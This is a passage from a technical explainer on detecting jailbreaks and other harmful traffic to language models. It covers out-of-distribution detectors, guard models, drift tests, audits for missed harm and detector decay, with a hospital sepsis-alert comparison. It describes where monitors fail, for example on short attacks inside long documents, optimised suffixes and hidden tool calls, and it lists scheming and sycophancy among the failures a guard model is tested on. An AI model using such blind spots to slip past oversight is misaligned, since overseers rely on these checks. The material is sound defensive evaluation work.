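Some researchers use no harmful examples and treat any text that differs from safe text as suspicious. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that jailbreaks and similar attacks are out of distribution by definition, since they must deviate from natural language to work. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts. It converts each new prompt into embeddings and measures where they lie relative to those of the safe prompts. Some of these measures also depend on the other prompts tested with it, so the same prompt can score differently when the traffic changes.

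The table compares one version of T3 with DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples. The middle column shows the share of safe prompts T3 would flag at a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| Harmful examples | T3, AUROC | T3, safe prompts flagged | DuoGuard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2% | 0.827 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17% | 0.824 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 59% | 0.801 |
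| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 88% | 0.853 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 88% | 0.842 |

OffensEval consists of tweets, while the safe prompts are curated instructions and assistant conversations, including some from Dolly. A detector that only recognised tweets would do well on that comparison. T3 is barely better than chance on XSTest, where the harmful prompts are short, ordinary-looking questions. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that harmful prompts must be atypical.

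T3's results in other languages have the same problem. Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on English text and found an AUROC of about 0.98 for toxic text in each of 14 languages. But the safe prompts in the comparison came from the same collections as the safe training data, so the test can't show whether T3 would let harmless Japanese or Arabic through.

Chen and colleagues detect anomalies in a language model's activations instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of thousands. One of their methods groups safe examples into clusters and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. On the five larger models they tested, the best method trained without harmful examples had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.08 below that of a probe trained on labelled harm. But at a 5% false-positive rate, the best such method for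 each model caught only 46% to 73% of unsafe responses, compared with 91% to 96% for the probe. The probe was tested on the same kinds of harm it was trained on, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

New harmless data hurt detection more than the lack of harmful examples did. When Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets absent from training, the cluster method's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. On four of the six models, the method then rated harmless inputs about as suspicious as harmful ones, or more so. The two kinds of input fell into different clusters, however, so the researchers could rescale the scores within each cluster. With labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, AUROC rose to at least 0.96. But this rescaling requires harmful examples, which the method was meant to do without.

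### Limits on learning what is unfamiliar

Without assumptions about the new inputs, no detector can promise to catch them. Any rule that passes 95% of familiar inputs defines a region of inputs that pass, and a new kind of harm could lie entirely inside it. If the new inputs overlap with familiar ones, even a detector designed with full knowledge of both has a limit. At a false-positive rate of α, it can detect at most

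α + TV(familiar, new),

where TV is the total variation distance defined earlier. If attackers write so much like ordinary users that this distance is 0.3, no detector that sees only the text can catch more than 35% of their messages at 5% false positives.

Zhang and colleagues exclude the overlap by calling a distribution out-of-distribution only if nearly all of it lies where familiar inputs almost never occur. Harmful requests in plain language don't meet that condition.

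Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough safe examples and stable clusters, their fitted detector makes nearly the same decisions on safe inputs as an ideal detector that knows the safe distribution. The number of examples needed depends mainly on how many features are active within a cluster and only weakly on the total number of features. Whether the ideal detector catches harmful inputs depends on what those inputs look like, which can't be learned from safe data.

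Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that practical scores measure uncertainty or distance between activations, which are different from unfamiliarity. They argue that confusing these causes errors that larger models and more data don't remove. A classifier can be uncertain about a borderline question on medicine doses even though it has seen many such questions. It can also confidently classify a new attack as harmless if it has learned to ignore whatever makes the attack new.

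### Adding unfamiliarity to a guard model

An operator can also add an unfamiliarity score to an ordinary gate. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this on failures that they had deliberately kept out of training. They trained a guard model on about 85,000 labelled conversations and combined its score with an unfamiliarity score:

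combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar harm and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows detection rates for a guard based on Gemma 2 9B, alone and with two unfamiliarity scores, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance.

| Unseen failure | Guard alone | With both scores |
|---|---|---|
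| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The published average catch rates are 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both scores, but they include familiar harm, of which the guard caught 91%. Over just the seven unseen failures, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%. That gain is still useful, since in another model family a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with the added scores did at least as well on average as a 32-billion-parameter guard without them.

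The added scores barely helped with insecure code and deception about tools. Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a few odd tokens in a tool call hardly change it. Similarly, a short attack hardly changed the average score of a long document in the Gemini tests.

The improvement also depends on harmless traffic staying familiar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, and the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. If 1% of harmless traffic were in Swahili, the overall false-positive rate would roughly double, from 1% to 2%, and almost every Swahili speaker would be affected. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define "familiar" reduced the false-positive rate for Swahili to 7.6%. This fix needs few examples, but the operator has to notice the problem first, and 7.6% is still well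 over the 1% budget.

### Handling a flagged input

The harm from these false flags depends on what the system does next. It can abstain, which means it declines to decide automatically and either refuses the request or sends it to a person. Refusing a harmless request because it is in Swahili would be a poor response. The system can also pass the input to a stronger detector, so that an unfamiliar harmless request takes extra computation and perhaps more time.

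Suppose the first stage sends 5% of harmless traffic to a stronger detector, which wrongly flags 2% of that traffic. Together, the two stages then block only 0.1% of harmless traffic. If the first stage flags 60% of a new kind of attack as unfamiliar and the stronger detector catches 80% of those, the two stages together catch 48%. The operator should set the second threshold using harmless inputs that the first stage has flagged. Inputs that score as unusual on one detector may also score higher on another, so a threshold set on ordinary traffic could give far more than 2% false positives on the flagged inputs.

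*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tests a related cascade in which a small guard model handles most inputs and defers the uncertain ones to a larger guard. With guards of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, the cascade came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy at 55% lower cost. Routing by uncertainty doesn't help with confident misses like those Biswas found, but routing by an unfamiliarity score could send some of them to the larger guard.

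### Tests on windows of traffic

A single odd message is weak evidence that the control set is out of date, so drift tests use many messages. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the gate's recent scores with a stored reference sample, using the distance described earlier, the largest gap between two sets' shares of scores below a threshold. For a single test of w messages against a very large reference sample, the 5% critical value is about 1.36/√w, or 0.136 for 100 messages. The test detects any sufficiently large change in the distribution of scores, in either direction.

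Traffic can change without moving the scores, so an operator may also compare embeddings. A common kernel test computes the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are different messages from the recent window, y and y′ are different messages from the reference sample, and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) measures how close two embeddings are. If both samples come from the same distribution, pairs across the samples are about as close as pairs within them, and the result is near zero. To find the threshold, the operator can pool reference messages, split them at random many times, and see how large the value gets by chance.

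Fisher's method, the standard way to combine the conformal p-values of individual messages, raises too many false alarms. It adds up −2 log p over all the messages and raises an alarm if the total is too high. Bates and colleagues show that with a batch three times as large as the control set, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5%, and it approaches 50% for very large batches. This happens because all the p-values share one control set, so if its scores happen to be low, every p-value tends to be too small and the errors add up.

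Repeated checking causes another problem. An operator who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on 100 independent windows has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. A betting test avoids this by keeping a running wealth W that starts at 1 and changes with each score s:

new W = old W × (1 + λ(s − μ₀)),

where μ₀ is the mean score before any shift and λ is a bet chosen before seeing s. If μ₀ is 0.1 and λ is 2, a score of 0.6 doubles the wealth and a score of 0 reduces it by a fifth. While the mean stays at μ₀, no betting strategy can make the expected wealth grow. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs. Five scores of 0.6 in a row would take it to 32 and raise an alarm.

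### Four classifiers and five shifts

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested drift monitoring on the scores of four safety classifiers. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted set. The shifted sets were paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (a mix of English and other languages spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long harmless text, public jailbreaks, and harmful prompts with machine-optimised suffixes. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream.

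Of 800 runs, 86.8% raised an alarm after the shift began and raised no alarm on a separate harmless stream. With the shorter window, the alarm came after an average of 39.7 shifted inputs. The table gives the average delay for each combination across both window sizes.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long wrappers | Public jailbreaks | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
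| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The test missed no shifts. In the other 106 runs, it raised a false alarm before the shift, on the harmless stream, or both. But the shifts were extreme, because traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful within one message. Leong states that the experiment measures whether the test detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects lost accuracy. The alarm would have gone off even if the classifier had caught every harmful prompt.

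The long wrappers show this most clearly. The test code cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 examples the classifiers received only harmless wrapper text. The alarm still went off after 25 to 47 inputs.

Detection was much harder when the shift affected only part of the traffic. In a simulation with DeBERTa and a window of 100, the test detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of inputs were shifted. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate with 4% of inputs shifted, after about 930 messages.

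The four classifiers raised false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of harmless 500-prompt streams. A service with a million messages a day would process 2,000 such streams, so even a 2% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day. Leong took the highest test value from each of 50 harmless streams and set each threshold at the 97th percentile of those values, which falls between the second- and third-highest. Even if the streams were independent, a threshold set this way could plausibly have a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 12%, so sampling error alone might explain the differences between classifiers.

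A drift test can also give false alarms because its control set doesn't match the harmless traffic. When Leong kept DeBERTa's threshold but replaced the harmless stream with prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic brought them down to 2.6%. The increase would have been larger if Leong had not first removed prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which included 62% of the creative writing. CUSUM gave an alarm every time in one run on the mixed traffic but gave false alarms at about the usual rate in another, and Leong did not resolve the contradiction.

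The betting test detected all 120 shifts in a smaller comparison and gave no false alarms on 40 harmless streams. It took 35.7 inputs on average to detect a shift, compared with 27.5 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with the same reference scores. Its guarantee also requires the exact mean μ₀. In simulated streams of 500 messages with a 5% limit, false alarms were at most 0.8% with the true mean and up to 4.5% with a mean estimated from 500 scores. In a longer stream, a small error in μ₀ would keep adding to the wealth and could eventually cause a false alarm.

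### Reweighting after an alarm

After an alarm, an operator might try to adapt the threshold without labels by giving more weight to control examples that resemble the new traffic. Leong estimated the weights with a logistic regression trained to tell old embeddings from new ones, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly, so every control example got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the correction silently left the threshold unchanged.

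The effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, was misleading here. It was 300 out of 300, which normally indicates that reweighting has reduced precision only slightly. An operator should therefore also check how many weights are at their limits.

The perfect separation came partly from having too many dimensions for the number of examples. Text-Moderation's embeddings have 768 dimensions. When Leong randomly split 500 of its embeddings from the same harmless source into two groups, the regression separated the groups with 94% accuracy on the training examples, but its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.53, close to chance.

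Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions made the weights vary again. Leong measured coverage, the share of inputs for which the system's set of plausible labels includes the true one, with a target of 90%. On public jailbreaks, this reduction raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

Those gains don't show that the gate made better decisions. The system abstains when it lists both labels as plausible, or neither, and Leong did not measure how often that happened. A system that always listed both labels would have 100% coverage but never make a decision. In addition, the control examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, a change that reweighting for covariate shift isn't designed to correct.

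### Rare harm and familiar harm

Drift tests are most sensitive to changes in the bulk of the traffic, which consists of harmless messages. The table shows the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test applied to the earlier bell-curve gate, with a threshold of 2.33 and one harmful message in 1,000. The third column gives the window size at which the true gap between the distributions equals the 5% critical value, assuming a very large reference sample.

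| Change | Largest gap | Messages needed | Effect on the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mean rises by 0.5 | 0.20 | about 50 | false positives rise from 1% to 3.4% |
| Harmless mean falls by 0.5 | 0.20 | about 50 | false positives fall from 1% to 0.2% |
| Harmful share rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.008 | about 30,000 | error rates stay the same |
| Harmful mean falls from 3 to 2 | 0.0004 | about 13 million | misses rise from 25% to 63% |

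The test detects a fall in false positives as quickly as a rise. It is by far the slowest to detect the last change, the only one that makes the gate miss a larger share of harmful messages. By the time 13 million messages had arrived, about 13,000 would have been harmful, and the gate would have let through about 8,000 of those.

Tests on single inputs don't depend on the base rate in this way, but they detect harm only when it looks unusual. Feng and colleagues plotted a guard model's activations and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Extreme sycophancy and attempts to control the user fell along the same line, although neither was in the guard's training data. For failures like these, Mahalanobis distance added relatively little to what the guard already detected.

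## Finding the harm that passes the gate

Operators hear about false positives because reviewers read the flagged inputs and users complain about wrong flags. Misses are harder to find because they are among the inputs that passed, which usually nobody reads. Drift tests would need millions of messages to detect a change in rare harmful ones, so operators have to label some of the traffic that passed to measure the miss rate.

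Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients with a positive screening result, their records show no cases that the screening missed, so it appears to catch every case. Machine-learning researchers call it the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get labeled. If reviewers read only flagged inputs, the gate's apparent detection rate is 100%, whatever its real detection rate is.

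### When detection falls from 80% to 30%

Suppose a gate with a 1% false-positive rate handles a million inputs a day, 100 of them harmful. It wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. If it also detects 80% of the harmful ones, it flags 10,079 inputs in total. If a new jailbreak cuts detection to 30%, the total falls to 10,029. The number of false flags varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 100, even if the inputs are independent, so a drop of 50 is too small to distinguish from normal daily variation.

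If a new jailbreak cuts detection from 80% to 30% and attackers still send 100 harmful inputs a day, reviewers who read every flag would see confirmed harm fall from 80 inputs a day to 30. They would see the same fall if detection stayed at 80% and attackers sent 38 harmful inputs, so the team might mistake worse detection for fewer attacks. If the new jailbreak adds to the old attacks instead of replacing them, the count may not fall at all. At 30% detection, reviewers would still confirm 80 inputs a day if attackers sent 267.

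This one-sided feedback can also make a gate more permissive over time, because operators loosen it after complaints about false positives and rarely get a reason to tighten it again. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes this pattern in shared collections of rules for detecting cyberattacks, where changes that suppress false positives accumulate and persist. An earlier study of nine years of these rules found that when maintainers reversed a change, they typically did so within five days, but that figure leaves out the changes they never reversed.

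### Random audits and the errors of labellers

When the gate detects 30% of harmful inputs, it passes about 990,000 inputs a day, 70 of them harmful. A reviewer who reads passed inputs at random has to read about 14,000 to find one harmful input on average, and about 42,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Telling an 80% detection rate from a 30% one takes even more reading. Among 100,000 passed inputs, about two are harmful if detection is 80%, and about seven if it is 30%. An operator who reads them all and raises an alarm at five or more misses has an 83% chance of noticing a drop to 30%, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if detection is still 80%. To calculate the miss rate, the operator also needs to count the harmful inputs among those the gate flagged.

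A language model can read 100,000 inputs cheaply, but its own false positives then swamp the result. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily audit at Pinterest that estimates what share of the content users see violates a policy. If θ is the true share, r the labeller's detection rate and f its false-positive rate, then

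measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ).

In the example, 0.007% of the inputs that pass the gate are harmful. A labeller with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would label 0.106% of all passed inputs harmful, and 94% of those labels would be wrong. Before the gate's detection rate fell, the labeller would have reported 0.102%, so the measured share barely changes even though the number of harmful inputs the gate misses more than triples.

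If the operator knows r and f, a standard correction recovers the true share as (measured share − f)/(r − f). But the operator would have to know f very precisely. An estimate of f from 10,000 harmless examples has a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, more than four times the true share.

Having people check the positive labels is more practical. Among 100,000 passed inputs, the labeller would mark about 106 as harmful, six of them correctly, and one reviewer could read these in a day. This removes most of the false positives but does not find the harmful inputs that the labeller missed.

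People also miss rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images on average. In the example, harmful inputs are even rarer, at about 6% of the inputs that reach the human reviewer.

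Adding reviewers didn't help at that rate. If each reviewer recognises a harmful case with probability p, a majority of three recognises it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. In the students' results, the miss rate at 10% prevalence rose as the majority vote included more people. An operator could instead escalate an input as soon as one reviewer calls it harmful, at the cost of more false positives.

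Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the other images. When they also appeared in 20% of the feedback images, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Raising the share in the feedback images to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, although the images to be labelled hadn't changed.

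The researchers also asked some participants for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and used the images with known answers to correct both the individual estimates and the averages of nine people. With 20% cancerous cells in the feedback, this cut the group's miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Simple yes-or-no votes from nine people had missed 28%. These were mostly brief judgements by non-experts about images, so the figures may not carry over to trained safety reviewers. But an operator can use the same method by mixing known harmful inputs into the reviewers' queue, and can also use those inputs to measure how many the reviewers miss.

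### Sampling near the threshold

An audit finds more missed harmful inputs per input reviewed if it concentrates on inputs that nearly triggered the gate. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow the earlier bell curve with mean 0, the threshold is 2.33, and the scores of harmful inputs now have a mean of 1.8, so the gate catches 30% of harmful inputs. The table splits the inputs that passed the gate in one day at a score of 1.

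| Score | Passed inputs | Misses | Inputs read per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.33 | 149,000 | 49 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 | 841,000 | 21 | 40,000 |

An auditor who reads 8,000 inputs from the upper band and 2,000 from the lower one can expect to find 2.7 misses, compared with 0.7 in a random sample of 10,000. To estimate the total number of misses, the auditor weights each miss by the number of inputs it represents, which is about 19 in the upper band and about 420 in the lower one. This estimate is correct on average, no matter how the harmful scores are distributed.

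On a typical day, though, the estimate is too low. The auditor has only a 5% chance of finding a miss in the lower band, and finding one adds 420 to the estimate. On the other 95% of days, the estimate averages 49 misses instead of 70. The prompt injections that Biswas' detectors missed typically scored well below the threshold, so many of the misses in a real audit could lie in the band the auditor reads least.

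Pinterest's audit uses a smoother version of this method. It samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models, plus a small constant that keeps low-scoring items in the sample. The risk score is used only to choose which items to label. In three policy areas, this method raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 over sampling by views alone.

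Dobi and colleagues also used a simulation to test how strongly sampling should favour high scores. With 0.5% of items in violation and 10,000 labels, sampling by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Sampling by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself, because the few low-scoring violations then had very large weights. When the researchers made the score much worse at separating violations from other items, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval widened by 63%. An operator can therefore sample by the gate's own score even when the gate may be failing, as long as every passed input keeps a reasonable chance of selection.

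Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas and can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the share of items that violate policy. The company keeps these shares confidential, but they must be far higher than in the example. A sample must contain about 15 misses for the 95% margin of error to fall to half the estimated number of misses. With 70 misses a day among 990,000 inputs that pass the gate, this requires a random sample of about 217,000 of those inputs.

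### Second detectors, planted cases and reports

A second detector that works differently from the gate can pick out passed inputs for people to read. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, built one for general-purpose jailbreaks, which are texts that can carry any harmful request past a model's safety training. It tests what a prompt does instead of how it looks:

1. A moderation tool checks whether the model's response was harmful. If not, the process stops.
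2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it.
3. The system inserts ten other harmful requests into the jailbreak and sends the results to a small chat model.
4. If the responses cover at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

At a 1% false-positive rate, this detector caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output and 81.5% of all attempts. An ordinary classifier that Piet and colleagues retrained every week did better on the same data, so the detector is useful for catching attempts that the classifier missed. Of those attempts, 57% had produced a harmful response. The detector caught three quarters of these harmful cases, which made up 43% of all the classifier's misses.

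If these rates held in the daily example, the second detector would flag about 9,900 harmless inputs and 30 of the 70 misses. Reviewers would find one miss in every 330 inputs they read, instead of one in 14,000.

Two detectors can also estimate how much harm both of them missed. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the detectors' errors are independent,

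total harmful inputs = (caught by the first × caught by the second) / caught by both.

The errors probably aren't independent. Piet and colleagues' second detector caught 81.5% of all attempts but only 43% of those that the classifier missed, so attacks that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other. At those rates, the gate in the example catches 30 harmful inputs, the second detector catches 54, and both catch 24. The formula then gives about 67 harmful inputs instead of the true 100, and a miss rate of 55% instead of the true 70%. Such an estimate is therefore best treated as a lower limit.

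Planted test cases are known harmful inputs that the operator sends through the live system. If the operator plants 50 a day and detection falls from 80% to 30%, the gate catches about 15 of them instead of 40, so one day is enough to notice the drop. Planted cases also reveal technical faults, such as a gate that silently cuts off long inputs. But they measure detection only for the kinds of attack the operator thought to plant, so the result would stay at about 40 out of 50 even if a new jailbreak were getting past the gate.

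User reports depend on someone having a reason to complain. Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report harmful content they were looking for, and that rare harms produce too few reports to monitor. At Pinterest, the audited share of violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. The problem is worse for a gate against misuse, because the person who receives the harmful answer is often the attacker. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that the gate isn't missing a kind of harm, though reports can prove that it is.

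Incident reviews start from known harm and trace it back through the logs. One incident can reveal an attack that no audit had sampled, and the operator can then search stored traffic for similar inputs. The search can go back only as far as the operator keeps logs, which is 30 days for Anthropic's Fable models. Incident reviews can't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered.

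### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

An operator who has a few reliable human labels and many unreliable machine labels can combine them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use machine labels to make the estimate less noisy and human labels to correct its bias. Their estimate of the error rate at each step is

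η × (machine-judged error rate on unlabelled inputs) + (true error rate on labelled inputs) − η × (machine-judged error rate on labelled inputs).

The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine labels. Suppose η is 1 and the error rate is 12% by machine labels on the outputs that people haven't labelled. On the outputs that people have labelled, the error rate is 12.5% by machine labels and 10% by human labels. The machine labels overstate the error rate by 2.5 points, and subtracting this from 12% gives an estimate of 9.5%. The estimate is correct on average however bad the machine labels are, provided that both groups of inputs are random draws from the same traffic.

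The monitor averages these estimates over all steps so far and computes a lower confidence limit that holds at all steps at once. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit on the original error rate plus a tolerance that the operator chose. If the true average stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a fixed value, 25% in the main tests.

Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor with one true label and 15 machine labels per step. In the first test, noise gradually degraded a classifier's input images. In the second, questions that a small language model couldn't answer began to arrive at step 200. The table shows the approximate step at which each monitor raised the alarm.

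| Test | True average exceeds the tolerance | True labels only | True and machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The machine labels shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. Better labellers shortened it more. When GPT-4.1 supplied the labels and the monitor adjusted η as it went, the alarm in the language-model test came at about step 450. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm in the image test.

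Both tests involved frequent errors, and the gain nearly disappears when misses are rare. The best η depends on how closely the machine labels track the true ones. The labeller from the earlier example detects 90% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 0.007% of passed inputs are harmful, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a best η of about 0.06, and the machine labels then reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 5%. With η at 1, they would make the variance about 14 times as large, because the labeller's false positives far outnumber the real misses. The method would work better on a preselected set where harm is more common, such as the inputs that a second detector flagged.

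The monitor also reacts slowly to a change that comes late, because it averages over the whole period since launch. Suppose it takes one step a day, the miss rate jumps from 20% to 70% after a year, and the tolerance is 5 points. The average takes 41 days after the jump to rise by more than 5 points, and the statistical evidence can't start to accumulate until it does. An operator could restart the average every month, but would have to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

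### Detectors left unchanged for months

Piet and colleagues also measured how quickly a detector's miss rate rises when nobody updates it. Their data set covers February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks, then left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

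They compared this detector with one that they retrained every week. The table shows detection rates at equal false-positive rates.

| Detector | Whole period, 1% false positives | Whole period, 0.1% | Last month, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained every week | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The weekly retraining used the detector's own classifications as labels, and over the whole period it worked as well as retraining on human labels. Comparing the retrained and unchanged detectors shows that the unchanged one had become worse at ranking prompts. The comparison doesn't quite test a frozen threshold, because holding the false-positive rate at exactly 0.1% requires knowing the scores of the harmless test prompts.

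The unchanged detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks after nine months, although its miss rate rose 27-fold. With 100 attacks a day, misses would go from one every five days to between five and six a day. The estimate is rough because about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from 76 templates, which Piet and colleagues sampled according to votes on a website where users shared jailbreaks. A miss rate of 5.5% over four weeks corresponds to about 20 prompts, which could come from a few templates that happened to be popular at the time.

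Another reason for the slow decline is that people wrote the attacks in the data by hand, shared them publicly and modified them gradually. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were unaware of the detector. One new technique can cause far more misses than nine months of gradual change. When the researchers tried two kinds of machine-optimised attack that were absent from the data, even the weekly retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful output. The second detector, which tests what a prompt does, caught 51% and 79%.

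A newer study of malware detection covers a longer period. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on the first three months of a 14-month collection, fixed its threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate, and tested it on each later month. AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but the false-positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

Misses grew mainly because the mix of malware changed. Families absent from training rose from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of the malware in those families, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% in familiar families. In the last two months it missed 3.8% of all malware, while a detector retrained every month missed 0.5%. On another collection, detection stayed above 99.8% for four months, so time alone doesn't determine how much detection declines.

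*DRIFT* (2026) reports a steeper decline for detectors of the web addresses that malware generates to contact its operators. It trained three detectors on data from one year and tested them on later years up to 2025. All three missed sharply more of these addresses as the gap widened. Malware authors can change the generating algorithm whenever they like, so these addresses are a closer parallel to jailbreaks than malware files are.

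### A sepsis alert that missed two thirds of patients

Hospitals provide an older example of a fixed threshold whose misses went uncounted. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. They used an alert threshold of 6, within the developer's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

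Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. The researchers could count the misses because they applied the same definition of sepsis to every patient's record, whether or not the model raised an alert. A hospital that followed up on just the alerts would have seen only the 843 cases the model caught.

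Changing the threshold would not have fixed the model. Its AUROC was 0.63. If the risk scores of patients with and without sepsis followed bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of sepsis cases would have meant alerts for about 65% of the other patients.

The result also doesn't show that the model had deteriorated since its development. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that the company's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. Part of the gap between the two evaluations therefore comes from what each side counted as a case.

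Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Ninety-five health-care organisations were using it by August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first version.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four. The researchers also found the threshold for each site that would have caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

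| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% detection | False positives | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

A hospital that copied its threshold from another could miss far more patients than it expected. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 missed 40% of cases, and Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed more.

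Verification bias remains in the new figures. The definition of sepsis requires that doctors ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated doesn't count as a miss. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would turn some flagged patients into confirmed cases. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that the share of patients meeting the definition didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that alerts added few confirmed cases.

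The study also left out patients who met the definition within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers detection there from 60% to about 42%.

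## Resetting the threshold or retraining the detector

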